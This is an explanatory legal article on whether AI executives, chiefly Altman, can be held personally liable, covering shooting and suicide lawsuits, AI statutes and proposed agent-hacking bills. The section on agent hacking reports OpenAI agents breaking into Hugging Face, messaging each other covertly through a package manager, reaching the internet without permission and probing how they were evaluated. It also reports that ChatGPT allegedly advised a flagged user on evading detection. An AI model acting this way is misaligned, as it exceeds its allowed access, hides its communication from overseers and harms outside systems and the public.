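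Directors cannot use the business judgment rule against an injured outsider, but they have a defence if they reasonably relied on expert advice or reasonably left the decision to someone better placed to make it. The court added that directors are liable only if their conduct was "clearly unreasonable" given what they knew at the time, and that a claimant must prove the case against each director separately. General authority over the business is not enough to make a director liable. The court warned that claimants could otherwise allege that directors had ratified "virtually any aspect of corporate conduct".

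Chief Justice Rose Bird agreed with the result but wrote separately about the board's failure to act. The law generally does not hold people liable for failing to help someone unless they have a special relationship with that person. A director's duty to the company does not create such a relationship with an outsider, though one can arise if the director takes on the company's duty to protect that outsider. This matters in the main lawsuits against Altman, which largely concern a telephone call that OpenAI did not make.

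### The shooting at Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI admits that its automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June, for what one of the lawsuits calls "gun violence activity and planning". It also admits that it closed the account without telling the police, and that she opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

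Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, accusing them of failing to warn the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. Thirty more people who had been at the school, including students and teachers, sued on 2 September, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The government of British Columbia sued on 21 September, and the local school district has sued too. By November there were 41 suits. The lead federal case is *Stacey v Altman*, brought by Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley is hearing the cases in the Northern District of California.

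The two sides disagree about most of what happened after the system flagged the account.

| Question | What the claimants allege | What OpenAI has answered |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the threat in June 2025? | Two employees who reviewed the account found a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities | The threat did not meet the company's threshold for telling the police |
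| Who rejected the recommendation? | Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, or someone who reported to him | Lehane was not involved, and public relations played no part |
| What about the second account? | OpenAI should have acted when she returned | OpenAI did not know of it until after the shooting |
| Did OpenAI have to warn anyone? | Yes, much as a psychotherapist would | No |

### What Altman is supposed to have done

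The allegations about Altman have changed. In April the claimants alleged that he and other leaders had overruled the safety team, according to The Star's *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026). They cited a February *Wall Street Journal* article for the company's internal discussions. In a September complaint, a teacher alleged that Lehane or someone under him had made the decision and that Altman had "ratified" it. She alleged this "on information and belief", meaning she believes it but does not yet have direct evidence. Claimants often have to plead this way because the company holds the records.

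Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved, and said that the investigations team and the legal department report to him. Bond quotes no similar denial about Altman, but by Kwon's account the decision would not have had to reach the chief executive.

In an open letter that a Tumbler Ridge newspaper published in April, Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", as quoted in OPB's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). The apology confirms that OpenAI made no report, which the company had already acknowledged, but it is weak evidence against Altman personally, because a chief executive can apologise for a decision that he first heard about eight months later.

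If Altman himself decided not to call the police, the *Frances T.* test easily applies. If he knew that the reviewers had recommended a call and let someone else overrule them, the claimants could argue that he ignored a known hazard. He might answer that he had reasonably left the matter to people with more expertise, but that would be less convincing if the reviewers were the experts. If nobody told him about the account, he would probably not be liable merely because he ran the company.

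The word "ratified" does not make clear which of these happened, and *Frances T.* gives judges a reason to be wary of it. The September complaints allege more specifically that Lehane and Altman approve decisions about whether to refer safety concerns to the police. If that was OpenAI's practice in June 2025, its internal records should show what Altman saw. If not, the claimants will need other evidence that he was involved.

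### Whether anyone had a duty to warn

On 18 November OpenAI and Altman asked Corley to dismiss all 41 suits, partly on the ground that nobody at OpenAI had a duty to warn (McIntyre 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). If nobody had that duty, Altman's role will not matter to the failure-to-warn claims.

A California precedent requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. Stacey argued in October that OpenAI had a similar responsibility because ChatGPT had played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. The defendants replied that neither they nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law.

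That is true, but it may not settle the matter. In *Frances T.* the owners' association also argued that it was not really a landlord, and the court treated it as one because it did a landlord's job. Stacey can make a comparable argument about ChatGPT. The comparison is weaker on control, because the association controlled the place where the attack happened, while OpenAI controlled an account but not Van Rootselaar, her weapons or the school. A judge would have to extend existing law considerably to find that the company owed a duty to people in another country who had never used its product.

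The defendants also argue that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. This argument fits the claims about what ChatGPT wrote to Van Rootselaar better than the claims about not reporting him to the police, because deciding not to report a threat is hard to describe as publishing anything. The two groups of claims could therefore have different outcomes. The claim that Altman approved the decision not to report is in the group about the police.

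Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that cases like this show the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. If the law required such reports, claimants would not need the argument about psychotherapists. They would still have to connect Altman to the breach, unless the law also made executives responsible.

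### California or British Columbia

OpenAI had first tried to move the litigation to Canada. In a motion on 2 September, it argued that the cases would overlap with "Canada's ongoing examination of its own institutions and policy choices" (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). The shooter's doctors, the school's staff and the police officers are in British Columbia, where a Californian court cannot compel them to give evidence. OpenAI also argued that the province's interest in understanding the tragedy "far outweighs" California's interest in regulating companies based there (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

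The province disagrees and has itself sued in California, alleging that OpenAI's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Varona, 2026, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). In November it argued that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's records of its internal review, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). The individual claimants added that nearly everyone who took part in the review was based in California, and warned that under British Columbia's wrongful death rules some families might recover little more than funeral costs.

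OpenAI's argument is reasonable for questions about the shooter's treatment, her access to guns and the local police response. It is much weaker for the claim against Altman, which depends on decisions made inside a California company. No ruling on where the cases should proceed appears to have been reported by early December.

### The order on the chat logs

On 3 December, Corley ruled on a separate dispute, refusing OpenAI and Altman's request to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT secret. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she found a "blanket" request for secrecy particularly inappropriate because the press had already published many of the messages.

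The defendants had cited an American law against disclosing people's electronic communications, Canadian privacy law and the continuing police investigation. Corley held that they had not shown the American law applied to ChatGPT. She noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that the province opposed it. She allowed only narrow redactions, including instructions for making weapons and some names. The logs are due to become public on 8 December, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

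The order concerns public access and does not decide liability. In it, Corley described ChatGPT's replies to a user who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems as "a central issue" in the cases. The magazine *Mother Jones* had reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar, who was using her second account, on how to avoid being flagged again. If the logs confirm this, they will help the claimants against OpenAI. They are less likely to help against Altman, because messages between a user and a chatbot will not show who decided what in June 2025, though the records of OpenAI's internal review might.

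### Shortened testing and the launch of GPT-4o

In another group of suits, the claimants blame Altman for launching a product, a decision that chief executives commonly make. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed it with ChatGPT. Their suit and the related Californian cases concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The claimants allege that Altman personally overrode safety staff and shortened the testing.

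OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death, but it acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That admission came from the company, more than a year after the May 2024 launch, so it does not establish what Altman knew at the time of the launch. To hold him liable for the launch itself, the claimants need to show that he knew of the risk by then.

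Altman's participation should be easier to prove here than in *Stacey*. A launch is a deliberate act, so the claimants do not need to prove a special duty to help others. An executive who overrode his safety staff cannot claim to have relied on their advice, although he might have had other advisers who thought the product was ready.

The harder part is connecting the launch to a particular death. Suppose OpenAI's staff wanted several more weeks to test whether GPT-4o would help people write malicious software. Skipping those tests might have been careless, but it would not have contributed to a suicide. The claimants would have to show that the skipped tests would probably have revealed how the model behaved with suicidal users, and that OpenAI would then have changed it. The link was much more direct in the Village Green case, because the board ordered the lights off and the attack happened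 that night.

Some of these cases concern people killed by a user. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Their families allege that ChatGPT encouraged his delusion that she was spying on him. The executor of Adams's estate sued in a California state court, which later consolidated the case with a dozen others, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court, and Altman is a defendant in both cases.

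The defendants argued that the federal suit duplicated the state one. On 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let both continue, because whether ChatGPT caused a user's suicide is not quite the same question as whether it caused him to kill someone else. Seeborg did not rule on whether Altman was liable.

### The founders of Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued both founders, the company and Google in Florida after her 14-year-old son became attached to a Character.AI chatbot and killed himself. Another family sued the same defendants in Texas.

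The judge in Garcia's case ruled early on the free-speech argument that OpenAI makes. In May 2025 she declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output was protected speech. Her ruling does not bind the court in California, and she might have reached a different view after hearing more evidence.

In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle, and the agreement included both founders. They did not disclose the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether Shazeer or De Freitas paid anything. Tech Justice Law, a legal advocacy group, still listed the Florida and Texas cases as active on 18 February, which is consistent with an unfinished settlement.

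Plaintiffs can more easily build a case against the founders of a young company than against the head of a large one, because founders often design the product themselves and have few managers between them and the engineers. The settlement meant that no court tested this advantage. Defendants can settle to avoid expense and bad publicity, so the settlement is not evidence that the founders were at fault.

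Even if Altman loses one of the California cases, he may not have to pay the damages himself, because OpenAI may be able to indemnify him. The families could collect from OpenAI if the court also held the company liable, so his personal liability would matter to them mainly if the company could not pay.

### Disputes that were not about injuries

Courts have resolved other claims against OpenAI's leaders without ruling on safety. Elon Musk, who had donated $38 million to OpenAI when it was a nonprofit, sued Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for $150 billion. He accused them of breaching their duties by turning OpenAI into a commercial business. In May 2026, after a three-week trial, jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late (The Media Line, *Federal Jury Dismisses Elon Musk’s $150 Billion Lawsuit Against OpenAI as Untimely*). The defence had shown that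 Musk knew of the plans for years, and this decided the case. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the case. Musk's lawyer said that he would appeal.

A court has also dismissed individual claims against OpenAI's leaders in a trademark case. The dismissal shows that an executive named in a suit may not remain a defendant, but a trademark case is a poor guide to how judges will treat claims about deaths.

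### Florida's suit against Altman

In June 2026 Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI, and it also named Altman as a defendant. According to Bond, the state alleges that OpenAI and Altman did not warn users of ChatGPT's dangers and advertised it as safe, even for children.

A state can claim that the company's advertising was misleading without proving that the company caused a particular person's death. Altman's role in marketing may also be easier to trace than his role in an internal review. If he publicly described ChatGPT as safe, there will be a record of what he said, and the dispute will be over whether it was misleading and what he knew at the time. If the state relies only on the company's statements, it will need evidence that he approved them.

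Florida's attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. Bond describes this as an investigation of OpenAI and mentions no executive as a target.

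## Laws and bills that do or do not reach AI executives

People who sue Altman have to rely on general law, because the statutes written for powerful AI models punish the company. The main AI safety laws in the European Union, California and New York contain no penalty for an executive who knew of a danger and let the business carry on. Legislators have gone further on related subjects such as online safety and cyber security. In October 2026 two American senators announced a bill on AI hacking under which, according to one of them, the heads of AI companies could face prison.

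### AI laws that punish the developer

The EU's AI Act places many of its duties on the "provider", the individual or organisation that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. A programmer who builds and sells a system alone could therefore be fined as a provider. When a company sells the system, the provider is the company rather than its chief executive.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, under the EU AI Act. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, so what managers knew can matter as evidence, but only against the company, which pays the fine. Member states set the penalties for many other breaches. They may be able to penalize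 individuals as well, but the Act does not require them to.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. If a developer fails to do so, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty from it of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and also penalizes the developer, by up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

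Comparison with the Gree case shows that these two laws leave out personal penalties for executives. Suppose the chief executive of a large AI developer learns that one of its models has caused a reportable incident, and orders staff to keep quiet until after a product launch. If the product were a dehumidifier, the executive could go to prison for up to five years. Under SB 53, the executive would owe nothing. The company could lose $1 million, which is very little for a business with the $500 million in annual revenue needed to count as "large" under the Act. SB 53 does protect employees who assess these risks and report them to the authorities, so it may help to produce evidence of what an executive knew, but anyone using that evidence against the executive would have to do so under a different law.

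### Managers under Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers social networks, search engines and other services that carry users' content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The Act also creates offences for managers, mostly over what the company tells Ofcom.

When Ofcom demands information, it can require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the answer. If the company then commits an offence by failing to answer, giving false information or destroying documents, a named manager who failed to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent it is also guilty. Named managers have a defence if they were not senior managers at the time, or did not know that the company had named them to Ofcom. The more serious offences, such as giving false information, carry up to two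 years in prison.

"All reasonable steps" is closer to the every-step defence than to the rule for bankers, since a manager who took four reasonable steps and omitted a fifth has not taken all of them. But failing to take all reasonable steps is part of the offence, so prosecutors have to prove the omission.

Managers can also be liable if the company defies Ofcom over certain duties to protect children. Ofcom must first investigate and issue a formal decision ordering the company to act. If the company ignores the order without a reasonable excuse, it commits an offence, and so does any director or manager whose consent, connivance or neglect contributed to it. British prosecutors use the same test for workplace accidents. In Ofcom cases, there is rarely much doubt about when managers learned of the problem, because the regulator has put it in writing. But an executive who hears of a danger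 from his own staff months earlier commits no offence of this kind by waiting for Ofcom to find it.

The Act covers only some chatbots. It applies to services on which users share chatbots they have made, and to those that search many websites to answer a question. It was not written for chatbots that talk to one user at a time and draw only on their own model. In February 2026 the British government said it would close this gap by making all chatbot providers follow the rules on illegal content. This change would also matter to executives, because the Act's offences for managers depend on whether it covers the service.

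### Boards and cyber security in the EU

The EU's NIS2 directive, which sets cyber-security rules for important industries, requires a company's management body to approve its security measures, oversee how staff carry them out, and take training. Member states must make it possible to hold members of that body liable if the company breaks these rules. For the most important businesses, such as energy suppliers and large cloud-computing companies, a regulator whose other measures have failed can ask for the chief executive to be temporarily banned from managing the company.

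NIS2 is a directive, so each country turns it into national law, and the form of personal liability varies. A board that has to approve the measures will find it harder to argue that nobody told it about them, as Boeing's directors argued about aircraft safety.

NIS2 does not list AI development among the industries it covers, so a developer falls under it only if it also does something on the list, such as selling cloud computing. The directive mainly requires companies to protect their own systems and services from attack. If a company's AI model broke into someone else's computers, the board's duties might apply only indirectly, because the company had failed to keep its own network under control.

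| Law | Who owes the main duties | Maximum fine for the company | Can it reach a manager? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | The provider | 3% of turnover or €15 million | No, unless the manager is personally the provider |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | $1 million per violation | No specific penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million | No specific penalty |
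| Britain's Online Safety Act | The service provider | 10% of revenue or £18 million | Yes, with prison for some offences |
| EU's NIS2 directive | The company and its management body | At least 2% of turnover or €10 million for the most important businesses | Yes, including a temporary ban for some chief executives |

### Hacking without a human hacker

American interest in new offences grew out of a series of break-ins by AI agents, which are AI systems that divide a goal into steps and carry them out, for example by writing code or logging in to websites. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). At a panel in Washington, the researcher Soham Mehta traced the incident to a training run that had begun in May (Keith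 2026, *Panel*). The agents had used a software package manager to pass messages to one another, accessed the internet without permission, and looked for information about how OpenAI was evaluating them.

Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) lists other cases: unauthorised activity on an Australian government website and more than 16,500 scans of the United Nations' site. It also reports that OpenAI has notified dozens of outside organisations.

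The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, does not fit these events well. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break in. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cyber-security unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the law as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, disagreed, arguing that only the developer involved in the first incident could plausibly have been surprised, and that after several more a company can no longer deny that it knows what its agents do.

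Kajunju treats knowledge of a risk as knowledge of an event, but American criminal law usually distinguishes between the two. A developer that has seen four break-ins knows that a fifth is possible, and may be reckless if it carries on without better controls. But it does not know that an agent will enter another computer, or which one.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the published accounts of the Hugging Face incident would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The comparison is persuasive against OpenAI, because American law often holds a company guilty of crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work. It would not be enough to convict Altman, because a chief executive would not share the guilt merely for running the company if a human employee had hacked Hugging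 Face without telling anyone.

Civil claims have fewer of these problems. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that a California statute now bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Claimants can also allege negligence, which does not require intent. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the break-ins under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

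Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. The bill deals separately with "operators", who run an agent, and "developers", who build it. A company can be both. OpenAI, for example, had built and was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

According to MeriTalk, the hacking law would apply to an operator that knowingly runs an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. This resembles an existing offence, which punishes someone who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. Unlike the existing offence, the hacking law would require the operator to know only that it was running the agent, not that the agent was breaking in.

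The word "recklessly" then becomes difficult to apply, because recklessness requires awareness of a risk and courts have no settled way to decide whether software is aware of anything. They would probably have to ask whether the operator was reckless instead. A newspaper article by Hawley, summarised in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, supports that reading by describing users who "deploy the agents in a reckless way".

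Suppose a travel agency uses an AI agent to look for cheap hotel rooms, and the agent breaks into a hotel's booking system to find unpublished prices. If nothing like this had happened before, the agency knowingly ran the agent but was not reckless. But if the agency's technician had seen the agent try stolen passwords the previous week, and the owner kept it running because it saved money, the owner was reckless.

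Developers would be criminally and civilly liable under the bill if they "knew, or had reason to know" of an agent's hacking capabilities and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. "Had reason to know" is constructive knowledge, a common standard in civil law. It is harsher on the accused than the test in the Gree case but less harsh than the *Park* rule. Hawley's article used a narrower test, describing charges against companies that "know" what their agents can do. The bill may require actual knowledge for a crime and constructive knowledge for a civil claim, though MeriTalk's summary applies the same test to both.

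For a large developer the difference may not matter much, because what it has to know about is a capability. Leading developers test whether their models can hack before they release them, so they will usually have the answer in their own files. A dispute about the knowledge date could still arise over a model in training. In May 2026 someone flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages and forced it to stop accepting new users. Independent researchers later attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating. If the researchers are right, prosecutors applying a test like the bill's could argue that OpenAI had reason to know two months before the Hugging Face break-in. (The Constitution forbids criminal laws that apply to past conduct, so nobody could face charges under the bill for either incident. Both could still count as warnings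 in a later case.)

Most cases against developers would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. The Keith panel asked whether OpenAI had isolated the training environment properly, watched what the agents were doing, and acted quickly once it found out. At the September hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, recommended compulsory "embedded evaluations" while companies develop AI systems and use them internally. He also wanted companies to preserve the written reasoning that agents produce as they work. But Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, warned at the same hearing that agents do too much work too quickly for people to supervise in detail, so companies use other AI systems to monitor them. A court would have to decide whether such monitoring is reasonable, with little established practice for comparison. The judges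 in the Ports of Auckland case had a similar difficulty, although they could point to a simple physical safeguard, traffic cones.

The bill would also let federal and state attorneys general sue to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences. While a model is still running, such a suit may be more useful than a prosecution two years later.

### Whether a chief executive could go to prison

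Murphy and Hawley described the bill differently. Murphy said that it "forces the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly or face prison time", and the headline of his press release, carried by Targeted News Service, also mentioned prison. Hawley wrote that he wanted to make "the corporations" liable.

A corporation cannot go to prison, so Murphy's statement can be right only if the offences apply to individuals. In MeriTalk's summary they apply to "operators" and "developers", but the summary does not define either term. If "developer" means any person who develops an agent, it might cover a founder who personally designs one, and perhaps the engineers, but it is an odd description of a chief executive who approves budgets and launch dates. "Knowingly run" also fits executives poorly, because research staff are the people who literally run an agent in training. A loosely drafted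 bill could therefore expose a junior engineer to prison more readily than the person who set the deadline.

Even if both words mean only the company, an executive might still be guilty, because federal law punishes anyone who helps someone else commit a crime, or wilfully causes it, as if they had committed it themselves. That person must generally know what is happening and intend to bring it about. An executive who read that a model had broken out of its test environment and ordered staff to remove the controls anyway might be guilty on this basis. An executive who never opened the report probably would not be, even though the company could be convicted because it had "reason to know". The bill's lower standard of knowledge would then help prosecutors convict OpenAI but would be of very little use to them in a case against Altman.

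Judges could in theory treat executives as responsible corporate officers, as they do under the food and drug law. But that doctrine developed around short prison sentences and products that consumers cannot check for themselves. The operator rule resembles a hacking offence that carries up to five years in prison for a first conviction if the losses reach $5,000. Courts would be reluctant to impose sentences that long on people for holding a position.

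Drafters who want a bill to reach executives can simply include a clause about them, as in the Consumer Product Safety Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. A bill without such a clause is best understood as a law about companies, under which an executive would be convicted only for a close personal part in the offence.

The bill has made little progress. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced it, but their press releases and Dickinson Wright, on 9 November, used the word "announced". No vote on it appears to have been reported. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an opinion piece against the proposal, called it unlikely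 to advance this year but expressed less certainty about the next Congress.

### Other proposals

Most of the other American bills also focus on companies. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with the Democrat Dick Durbin in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products, so that people could sue a developer whose lack of reasonable care injured them. States could keep stronger protections of their own, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the biggest developers to report incidents and to be able to shut down or slow their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors. The company would pay the penalties of up to $20 million a day, far more than California or New York can claim.

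The GUARD Act, another of Hawley's bills, would make it a crime for companies to knowingly offer minors AI companions that solicit or produce sexual content, according to the office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal, a co-sponsor.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, drafted a federal bill that reached the press in September 2026. It would let the government ask a court to block a dangerous model that lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes the company's head of federal affairs as saying that the draft preserved the role of state common law on liability. If so, claimants could still sue executives who took part in a wrong, as they do now in California.

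Florida's plan for criminal penalties could reach further. Forkast describes the plan as relying on the state's existing accomplice law, under which anyone who counsels or assists a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. The plan could cover those who own, control, distribute or profit from an AI system, and a chief executive might well count as someone who controls it. But accomplices ordinarily must intend the crime to happen, and a developer whose chatbot answered a gunman's questions had no such intention. Florida would have to show that the company or its managers knew much more than that its chatbot had answered such questions, or change what the law requires. If it dropped the intent requirement, the plan could criminalize distributors who didn't know of the danger.

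A proposal published by Tech Policy Press would create a new corporate offence for AI instead of applying old offences to it. This would avoid the question of whether software can be reckless, but a corporate offence doesn't cover executives unless it has a separate clause for them. Tsetis argues in *Fortune* that company leaders should be personally accountable.

Others doubt that liability should depend on anyone's state of mind. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has a model bill that would make companies strictly liable. Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports his concern that hacking laws may fail because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. The Keith panel discussed compulsory insurance for catastrophic harm,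 modelled on the American scheme for nuclear accidents.

For someone whose systems an AI agent has wrecked, strict liability with insurance is clearly better than prosecuting an executive, because it compensates them without requiring proof of what the executive knew. Its weakness is that the company pays the same whether its chief executive ignored warnings or received none. Punishing an executive who ignored warnings is a separate aim from compensating victims, and a legislature could pursue both.

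### A "morally binding" pledge

President Donald Trump prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, the day before the Senate hearing, he met AI executives at the White House, which announced that they had signed a statement of safety values. The statement included "layers of controls and audits" that companies should adopt. Trump called it "morally binding". Krishnan reports that Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound.

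The executives signed the document, but Roll Call quotes it as making "every company" responsible for developing its own technology safely, so its wording places no duty on the executives personally. It might still have some indirect legal force. A claimant who has to show that a safeguard was reasonable could point out that the defendant's chief executive had publicly endorsed that safeguard. If a company advertised its commitment and did not keep it, the Federal Trade Commission might treat that as deception.

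Several Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee shared the president's concern about competition. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst warned against falling behind China. RedState argued that heavy liability would have a chilling effect in the middle of a technological race. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) had already argued that the AI LEAD Act and another of Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy.

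The competition argument is stronger against personal liability than its supporters have noticed. The United States can fine or exclude a Chinese developer that does business there, but American prosecutors can rarely arrest its managers. They convicted Gree's executives in California, but nobody at the parent company in China stood trial. The threat of prison would therefore fall almost entirely on people who work for American companies. It is less clear how much it would slow them down, since a developer can go on developing an agent in a properly closed test environment.

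RedState also objected that the person who commits a crime should answer for it, and compared Hawley's proposal to making a car manufacturer pay when robbers use its car to get away. That objection is reasonable when a hacker tells an agent whom to attack, but it does not fit the Hugging Face break-in, where the developer was running the AI itself and no outsider directed the attack. The bill's separate rules for operators and developers partly address RedState's objection, but a developer with poor safeguards could still be liable for a customer's deliberate misuse. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause can move the cost of a civil claim from the developer to the customer, but it cannot transfer a criminal conviction.

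## Whether personal liability changes what executives do

Legislators who make executives personally liable usually expect them to take more care. The clearest evidence that this works comes from Bucourt's *Real Effects of Personal Liability* (2026), which found that factories in Ontario, Canada, cut their toxic releases by roughly a fifth after the directors of one bankrupt company had to pay for a clean-up themselves. But those directors were liable whether or not they had known about the pollution, and their insurance did not cover the clean-up. In most American shareholder suits, by contrast, companies and their insurers pay nearly everything.

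### When punishing a person adds something

A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes already has a reason to prevent that harm, and it can dismiss managers who take bad risks. Personal liability adds more when the company has too little money to pay the damages a court might order, which economists call being judgment-proof.

Suppose a chemical plant has a 5% chance of a leak that would cause $100 million of harm, and a $2 million valve would prevent it. The expected harm is $5 million, so the valve is worth buying. A company with assets of $200 million would buy it. A company with only $10 million cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss without the valve is only $500,000, and it may decide not to buy it.

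Suppose the law also makes the small company's chief executive liable, and she has savings of $3 million. Her own expected loss is only $150,000. But the company would pay for the valve, so she has good reason to order it if she owns few shares.

The example also shows why personal liability can make executives too cautious. If the valve cost $8 million, it would cost more than the harm it was expected to prevent, but installing it would still reduce the chief executive's own legal risk.

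Punishing individuals can also help when the company is rich. An executive may collect a bonus for this year's sales and leave before anyone discovers the harm. Later shareholders then bear the company's fine. The company could try to recover the bonus, but boards are not always willing to try. Boeing's directors, for example, let Dennis Muilenburg keep his share awards.

Personal liability adds much less incentive if the company indemnifies its executives. An insolvent company cannot pay the indemnity, so executives are most likely to pay out of their own pockets when the company's own liability has the least effect.

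### Who pays in practice

Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, looked for every case since 1980 in which an outside director (one with no management job) of an American public company had personally paid damages or legal costs. Settlement documents often don't show who paid, so they also interviewed lawyers at 91 firms, as well as insurers and brokers. They found 13 cases in about 25 years. Investors filed 3,239 federal securities suits between 1991 and 2004 alone.

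Ten of the 13 cases concerned failures of oversight, and the company was insolvent in nine of those ten. The examples below show how the usual protection failed.

| Company | What outside directors paid | Why they paid |
|---|---|---|
| WorldCom | $24.75 million between 12 directors | The company was insolvent, and the lead investor insisted on personal payments |
| Enron | $13 million between ten directors, plus $1.5 million in a pensions case | The same |
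| Trans Union | About $1.35 million, given to charity | The settlement exceeded the $10 million insurance policy, and the company's buyer asked for the donations after paying the rest |
| Ramtek | $300,000 between two directors, plus legal fees | The company had no insurance for its directors |
| Baldwin-United | Legal fees | The company sold this kind of insurance but had not bought any for its own directors |

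There was no evidence that the outside directors of WorldCom or Enron had knowingly taken part in fraud. Black and colleagues describe directors who "can't afford to win" because, without insurance, fighting even a baseless claim may cost more than settling it. Whether an outside director pays therefore depends heavily on the company's solvency and insurance, and much less on what the director knew. That makes the threat of personal liability a poor way to encourage directors to act on warnings.

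Officers pay somewhat more often than outside directors. *How Protective Is D&O Insurance in Securities Class Actions?* (Klausner, Hegland and Goforth, 2013) covers suits that investors filed between 2006 and 2010. They named the chief executive as a defendant in 93% of cases, but officers contributed their own money to only 2% of the settlements. The median payment by those officers was $600,000. No outside director had paid anything, although 18% of the cases were still open. Insurers paid the whole settlement in 58% of cases and part of it in another 28%.

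In suits filed from 2000 to 2005, officers paid towards about 5% of settlements, and outside directors towards only 13 out of 660, or 2%. The earlier search found the same number of payments by outside directors over a quarter of a century. Some of the 2000 to 2005 suits probably settled after that search ended, and it may also have missed some payments.

Regulators were much more likely than investors to penalise individuals. Klausner and colleagues found 65 cases in which investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, pursued the same people over the same conduct. The regulator imposed a fine or banned someone from running public companies in 60 of them, but an officer paid towards the investors' settlement in only five of those 60.

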